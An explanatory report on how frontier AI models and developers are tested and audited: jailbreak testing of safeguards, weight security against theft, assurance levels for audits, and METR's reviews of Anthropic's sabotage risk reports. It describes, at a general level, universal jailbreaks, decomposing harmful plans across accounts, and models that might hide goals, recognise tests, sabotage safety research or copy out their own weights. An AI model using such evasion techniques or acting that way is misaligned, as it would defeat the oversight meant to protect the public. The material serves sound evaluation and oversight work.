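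Anthropic responds to this uncertainty by relying on several arguments, so that its case for safety does not depend on test behavior alone. For Mythos 5.2, it accepted that the model's greater skill at acting covertly weakened two of those arguments, but judged the remaining evidence strong enough to keep the risk rating at "low". thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating but worries about the method, because if each new model weakens the case only slightly, Anthropic may keep accepting the case after it has stopped being convincing.

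## Tests of safeguards and of protection against theft

A developer can release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards stop most people from using those abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives such safeguards as the reason the company can sell Fable to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations that need it for biology or cybersecurity research must apply for it.

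When the cyber safeguards in Fable 5.1, the previous version, blocked a request, an older model called Opus 4.8 usually answered it instead. The safeguards blocked Fable consistently in every test of hacking ability, so Anthropic concluded that Fable gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did. That conclusion holds only while the safeguards work, because anyone who gets past them can use the full abilities of Mythos. The safeguards therefore need to be tested separately.

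### The layers of protection

The innermost layer is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. The developer adds filters around it, usually called classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers. Fable 5.1's cyber filter works in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags those that involve hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. This keeps costs down because the more expensive second stage runs on only a small share of conversations.

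Developers need account checks because they often can't tell from the wording of a request whether it is legitimate. A company's hired security tester and a criminal may both ask for help breaking into a server. Anthropic therefore blocks such work in Fable, and vetted customers can apply for fewer restrictions. Finally, the developer looks for suspicious patterns across many past conversations and bans the accounts responsible.

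Several imperfect safeguards can be strong together. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and a filter catches 99%, only one in 2,000 gets through, provided the two fail independently. But an attacker will look for a request that gets past both, so testers need to attack the whole system as well as each part.

### How testers measure safeguards

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with single requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. The model alone responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests, and to 99.53% when given the standing instructions used on Anthropic's website. Neither figure includes the effect of the filters, which reached the maximum score on a separate set of harmful cyber requests. Such tests help find gaps, but a high score on a fixed list is weak evidence that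 the safeguards would stop an attacker who keeps changing the request.

A filter could stop every harmful request by blocking everything, so testers also measure how often it blocks legitimate ones. Even a low rate can affect a lot of people. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. Only about one blocked request in 100 is harmful, so a developer can't sensibly ban every user who triggers the filter.

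Anthropic accepts some of these errors to leave a safety margin, setting its cyber filters to block requests that are probably harmless but somewhat resemble harmful ones. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are just as robust. Fewer blocks could mean that the filter is more accurate or merely more lenient, so testers have to attack both versions to tell which.

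The third measure is how long experts need to defeat the safeguards. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's biological safeguards, using a method that was already public. Getting past the second model's took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and safeguards outside biology were often much weaker. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

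The hours experts need to break a safeguard depend heavily on who the experts are and what access they have. Novices would take much longer to find a method themselves, but they may need only minutes to copy a published one. When testers fail, the hours they spent are only a lower limit on the time needed. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed them and found that four had led to a working attack, but in each case a weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

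Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask the same model 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. The attacker obtained useful information on two questions, both from the second group. By the rule of three, zero successes on the 100 harmful questions is still compatible with a success rate as high as about 3%.

None of these measures shows how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever its other features. This rule is sensible, but a developer that rates its own failures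 has an incentive to overstate what existing tools can do, which would lower the score.

### The British tests of OpenAI's safeguards

In May 2025, the UK institute began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI was building to keep ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers had unusually deep access, including unreleased versions of the safeguards, helpful-only models, and OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that checked conversations, and OpenAI could switch off individual protections to let the testers examine the others separately.

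The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some in the product's software and others by changing how it enforced its policies, and it retrained some filters. The testers also found settings that let harmful material pass without any check, a kind of fault that a test of the filter alone would miss.

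By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its experts could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated methods and set off many alerts. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. OpenAI does not date the individual fixes, so some may have come after the July release.

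The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found the product's two main security flaws after its public release. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration of the attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. One jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards because a narrow repair would have left related weaknesses in place. Such a redesign is much easier before customers depend on the product, a point eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* makes about Mythos 5.1, which the UK institute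 could not test before launch. The institute did test the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, before release.

### Why theft defeats most safeguards

Filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute notes that simple methods can remove them cheaply. The developer can't repair a stolen copy or one it has released openly. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may make a stolen copy less dangerous, because the model never learns that material. Early results are promising, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

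A security review starts with the model's weights. Reviewers find out where every copy is, including checkpoints and backups, and which people and programs can read it. They check whether one employee acting alone could copy a model, how closely the company vets its staff and suppliers, and who can physically reach the machines. They may also hire specialists to try to steal the weights and see whether anyone notices.

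Reviewers also check how fast data can leave the protected computers. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. At a gigabyte per second, a thief could copy it in about 33 minutes. With a limit of one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of catching it.

In 2024, the American research organization RAND proposed five levels of protection for weights, based on the attackers that each should usually stop:

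| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of those state hackers |

Developers' claims have mostly fallen in the middle of this range. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it claimed protection against criminal groups and most other attackers outside governments, but not against a determined state or a sophisticated insider. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended roughly level 2 for models that could help with biological weapons and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are only targets, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has met them because companies keep the details of their defenses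 secret to avoid helping thieves.

Weight security also protects against the model itself, which might try to send a copy of its weights elsewhere. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists weight security among the measures that could block harm from a misaligned model.

### The Cathedral intrusion

A company may protect its weights much better than its ordinary office systems. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's internal systems. Its researchers had tried for several days without success. They then used AI agents, which got in through flaws in third-party business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages.

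Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The company said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

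According to Inc. Russia, a business news site that summarizes The Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it followed normal industry practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI startup Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious, adding that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

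The intrusion is good evidence that Anthropic's business systems were weakly protected, but it provides little evidence about how well its weights were protected. Cathedral did not reach the weights, but it limited its own access and reported what it found, so the intrusion does not show how far a determined thief could go. Access to business systems can also help such a thief. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's frontier models, and a company's internal messages may reveal who has access to its weights or how it trains its models.

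Someone can also misuse a restricted model without stealing it. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* describes a group on the chat service Discord that allegedly gained access to Mythos through an outside contractor. Anthropic said its own systems were unaffected. A developer that discovers this kind of access can shut it off, which it can't do with a stolen copy.

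### Why safeguard results expire sooner

When a safeguard passes a test, this shows only that the testers did not find a way around it. A new method can later defeat the safeguard, and anyone who learns the method can use it. By contrast, if a test shows that a model can break into a browser, that finding remains true of the same weights.

In the month before it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. Within days of the release, Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users.

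Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Within three weeks, the shares of harmful and legitimate requests blocked had both changed, while the earlier findings about the model's hacking ability still applied.

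CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute built a system that automatically refines jailbreaks, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. As such systems spread, a safeguard that took an expert seven hours to defeat in 2025 may take much less human effort. The UK institute also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

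A jailbreak can also become less serious with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been very dangerous, but it would score 0 on Anthropic's scale today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. Testers therefore need to repeat both the attack and the comparison with other tools. For this reason, OpenAI and the UK institute planned their testing to continue beyond any single launch.

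## What an audit examines and how much access it needs

The tests described so far cover one model or its safeguards. But a developer has many models, changes them often and may keep the most capable ones to itself, so good results for one product are weak evidence about the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the developer as a whole.

Auditors would verify the developer's claims and judge its practices against its own safety framework, the law and industry best practice. Verifying claims alone would not be enough, because a company could claim only that it had thought about safety before a release.

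### Models, hardware and governance

An audit of a developer covers its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Models and systems include internal research models and versions made for particular customers, along with the filters, account checks and security around them. For hardware, auditors look at how many chips the company has, who has access to them and what they have been used for. For governance, they look at who can approve a release, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff cut corners.

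Auditors can check different kinds of evidence against each other. If a company lists four large training runs in a year but its chips were busy enough for five, the auditor knows to ask about the difference. If a policy requires a safety team to approve each release, the auditor can ask its members whether they had time to read the results.

### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor may assess one model correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

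The company may have a riskier model that the auditor never sees. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic shows how much unreleased models can matter. It covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument no longer holds when the internal models are included.

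The company may also change a product after the audit, even if the weights stay the same. Testing a model without internet access reveals little about what it can do with a web browser. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding, such as the model version and filter settings, and withdrawing the finding once those conditions no longer hold. They also propose reviewing governance once or twice a year, training runs and releases as they happen, and the public service's behavior continuously.

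A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack, but an attacker can split the plan into harmless-looking requests and send them from several accounts. A test of single conversations would miss this. An auditor can also wrongly judge a model dangerous by overlooking the controls that keep its risk low.

A company may protect its public service well but its research computers badly. An auditor who attacks only the public service would then miss the easiest way to steal the model's weights. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

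### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

What an auditor can conclude depends on what the company lets them see and do. The first two columns below follow Brundage and colleagues' definitions. Gray-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes both. Outside-the-box access is separate, and a company can combine it with any of the others.

| Access | What the auditor can see and do | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
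|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers | The model can do a certain task; a certain attack gets past its safeguards | The model lacks an ability; it did its best on the test |
| Gray-box | See part of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, the probabilities of possible answers or some activations | The model reasoned about cheating; it came close to giving a different answer | The written reasoning is complete |
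| White-box | Inspect all the weights and activations and the model's design | Suppressing a pattern linked to "this is a test" changes the model's behavior | The company trained the model as it describes; it has no riskier model |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, logs and internal documents; test helpful-only versions; train the model further | The company followed its own procedure; the model can do a task once its refusals are gone | The records are complete and honest |

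Refusals can hide a model's abilities from black-box testers, who also face practical problems. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that limits on the number of requests may leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics. Developers have also updated models during a test, or switched to weaker versions when their servers were busy, without telling the testers.

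Gray-box access can help auditors find rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to a question once in every 10,000 tries. An auditor who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing that answer, but one who can see the probability of every possible next word can find the risk with a single request.

White-box access lets auditors study a model much more deeply, but they cannot learn from its weights who approved its release or what other models the company has. For that, they need documents, computing records and interviews.

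Researchers use these terms differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), gray-box access means having the logs, prompts and records of tool use but none of the model's internals, which is what a business running another company's model usually has. *Expanding External Access* counts further training as gray-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as "outside-the-box" access. Their paper is also inconsistent, because it defines written reasoning and output probabilities as gray-box access but includes both in the "black-box" access for its most basic audit. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditor saw.

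### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor checks more directly and relies less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example conclusion | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
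| 2. Moderate | Months | Gray-box access to important systems; extensive documents, sample logs and interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | The auditor can see every major training run, and computing records rule out hidden runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
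| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and visits at short notice, by several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits on dangerous training, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to its cost estimates, and the figures for the top two levels are especially speculative because nobody has carried out such an audit. As of January 2026, it considered high assurance very difficult at best and very high assurance infeasible. It said high assurance might become possible in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. For the near term, it recommends limited assurance for all frontier AI and moderate assurance for the most advanced developers.

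The biggest change comes between moderate and high assurance. A moderate audit can find carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the company is not deceiving the auditor. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, discuss such deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel cars recognized emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. An AI developer could similarly give auditors a safer model than the one its customers use. Auditors can partly guard against this by comparing the statistical patterns in the two models' answers.

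A hidden training run is harder to detect. If a developer ran 100,000 chips as fast as those in the earlier hardware example all year, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the records left 3% of that unexplained, the missing 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough to train a model well above the European threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the auditor would have to account for more than 99% of the computing. Brundage and colleagues suggest cryptographic records of training for this, along with rewards for employees who report hidden computing.

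### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They then considered nine ways a model could do harm, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models.

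Brundage and colleagues count METR's outside check, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first audits at the limited level, though three of them work at METR and so are not neutral judges of it. The review began on August 20, 2025, about three months after Opus 4's release, so it could not have affected the decision to release that model.

METR read the unredacted report and a draft of a critical review by Anthropic's staff. It also saw sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the evidence behind the company's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold for autonomy. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities.

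One of Anthropic's answers, that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, was probably wrong. This matters because such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report. An auditor can catch this kind of honest mistake even at the lowest level of assurance if it asks a follow-up question.

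METR agreed that the risk was low. Its final review listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. METR still thought that Opus 4 might hide bad goals or recognize a test without writing out any reasoning. It also found that Anthropic had not explained how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. These doubts did not change METR's conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. That argument is reasonable for Opus 4 but becomes weaker as models become more capable.

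METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, which were part of the evidence that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from its predecessor. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the answers, though a single interview is a weak test. Readers can check even less because the answers remain unpublished, though METR says the redactions were justified. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, and METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

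### Later reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds more to doubt in Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6. It again agrees that the risk was very low, but criticizes the company's reliance on artificial scenarios that the model could probably recognize. The main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do a researcher's job was a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none of them believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of work on its tools. Five had at first said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them.

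METR was also more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A company deciding whether to release a model does not have that evidence. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the whole review, and METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

METR had much deeper access in the November 2026 study. Over about 11 weeks, it interviewed staff and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" how much the company's progress had sped up, which a reader of that version alone could not have discovered.

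Anthropic then redacted much of METR's evidence. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details would help other companies speed up too. Trusting METR is better than trusting the company about itself, but the public still has to do so without seeing much of the evidence.

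### Cost, leaks and box-ticking

Cost is the simplest objection to audits. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the 52-day run on 50,000 chips described earlier would cost about $125 million, so a $1 million audit would add less than 1%. A run the size of DeepSeek R1's would cost less than $5 million on the same assumptions, and a $600,000 audit would add about 13%. Brundage and colleagues reply that the depth of an audit should depend on the risk, and that automation may make some of the work cheaper. They admit that auditors may need to spend those savings on more thorough checks as models become more dangerous.

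Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder than finding the money. By one estimate, only a few hundred people were working full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Suggested remedies include training academics and combining specialist firms under a lead auditor. Keeping auditors independent of the companies they check, including evaluators embedded in a company's offices, is a separate issue from how much access they have.

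Companies also worry about leaks. An auditor with access to weights gives thieves another target, and one who works for several developers might carry secrets between them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential records to accountants and potential buyers. Auditors of AI models could work on the developer's premises, use monitored computers and divide the most sensitive material among several people. Software can also let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, while hiding the test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train its next model to pass. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models that no customer uses.

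The remaining objection is that audits will turn into box-ticking, with companies working to satisfy the checklist instead of reducing the danger. Brundage and colleagues take this seriously because inspectors have repeatedly found the same fault in financial auditing. They propose standardizing the evidence an auditor must collect but leaving the auditor free to choose methods, follow up on surprises and widen the inquiry. They also propose that an outside body inspect the auditors' work.

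METR's first review supports both the objection and the reply. Anthropic completed the checklist, but an auditor who relied on it alone would have accepted the wrong answer about the model's training. METR found the problem because it was free to ask for more than the checklist covered. That freedom may be harder to protect now that Illinois requires audits by law, since a company that buys an audit only to comply has little reason to want an auditor who asks for more.

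## Who carries out the tests

Developers test their own models, and sometimes they also let rivals, private evaluators or government institutes test them. To go beyond a checklist, an auditor needs expertise, access and the freedom to report unwelcome findings, and few testers have all three.

| Tester | Skill | Access | Independence | Security clearance | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
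| Developer's own team | Knows the model and its training best | Everything, from the first checkpoint | None from the company | Depends on the employee | The company decides |
| Rival developer | Similar skill, different tests | So far, public models with some safeguards relaxed | Independent, but a competitor | Depends on the employee | Each company publishes its own results |
| Private evaluator | Strong in its specialty, but small | Anything from a public chatbot to a company laptop | Varies with funding and contracts | Depends on the employee | Anything from a company veto to narrow redactions |
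| Government institute | Strong in national security | Early and sometimes deep, by voluntary agreement | Independent of companies, but not of politicians | Staff can work with classified information | The government decides |

### Developers and their rivals

A developer's own team can start testing before anyone else has seen the model, and it has the most computing power for the job. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how Newton Cheng, who ran cybersecurity testing at Anthropic in 2024, launched a thousand copies of a model with one click and sent them to hack simulated targets. A developer that dislikes the results can also retrain the model.

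The team's weakness is that its employer wants to release the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Mint that companies in a race can easily talk themselves into cutting tests short. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought the company had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. By November, METR had evidence of such a speedup.

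Rival developers have skills similar to those of a model's own developer and less reason to be lenient. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were sometimes too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but weaker at resisting jailbreaks.

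When Anthropic and a rival developer tested each other's models, the main benefit was a second set of tests. Anthropic wrote in its published findings that designers of behavioral scenarios have too many choices for any single team to explore them all. But the exchange took place after the models were released, and each company soon released a newer model that the other had not tested. A developer is unlikely to give a competitor its unreleased models, training records or unpublished methods, so rivals cannot do most of what an audit requires. Each side also knows that the other will grade it in return, which may encourage both to be polite.

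### From a company veto to an office in the building

Private evaluators can see more than a rival developer can, but until late 2026 they usually accepted the company's control over what they published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot in which four developers shared their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the pilot to be repeated at intervals rather than at each release. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

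When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before its release, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR (2026) said that OpenAI had not used its review to change any conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The warning was fair because an evaluator's good experience with a company does not show what the company would do with a finding that threatened a release.

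Anthropic gave up its veto over one evaluator, METR, on October 15, 2026. It gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic excluded architecture because it fears leaks, as evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter.

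METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's permission. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists these three subjects as examples of what METR can publish assessments of. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The six METR staff involved must not share what they learn, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it hard for the six to ask the rest of METR for a second opinion.

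Of Anthropic's outside evaluators, only METR has employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face.

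Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that the law requires a bank to accept its examiners, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. METR's team, with six people, is also smaller. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

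Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face breach and found six intrusions. Six evaluators working eight hours a day, at ten minutes per run, would need about 490 working days to read all the runs. If they read a random 1,000 instead, they would have about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six intrusions.

Evaluators therefore use AI to do much of the reading. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's part in the breach had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An evaluator who uses a developer's model to search that developer's records also has to trust the model not to overlook its own misconduct.

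### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four groups. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under a White House accord in which six companies agreed to independent evaluations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access and limits |
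|---|---|---|
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, centered on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to be agreed; a narrower scope than METR proposed in October |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they meet and can withhold some information |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
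| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", with little further detail |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes four claims that Apollo will check: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that staff could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the two before it, because finding no attempts in the tests or the company's records is much weaker evidence if a model can plan sabotage without leaving a trace.

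Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

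thezvi thinks OpenAI chose four good evaluators but has not kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, objecting that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an evaluator's team and sets different terms for each group. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a neutral critic, but the published terms bear out its complaint about access. An evaluator who can interview only people the company has picked may never meet the engineer who objected to a release.

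OpenAI's approach has one advantage over Anthropic's, which is that it brings in four groups with different specialties. It would be stronger if all four were free to investigate any problem they found. No common standard yet defines how much access is enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means.

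### What redaction costs readers

METR's November 2026 assessment of research speed at Anthropic shows how much readers can miss even when an evaluator has extensive access. METR saw unreleased models' scores, as well as data on computing use, staff surveys and the company's spending on AI agents. It held about 15 interviews, worked closely with two Anthropic specialists on the question, and then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages.

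METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports both estimates. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

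Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and METR kept the right to tell readers so and to disclose the redactions.

The missing evidence matters most for METR's forecast. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from continuing over the following 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. METR also said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a reader without that information cannot tell whether its final view is sound.

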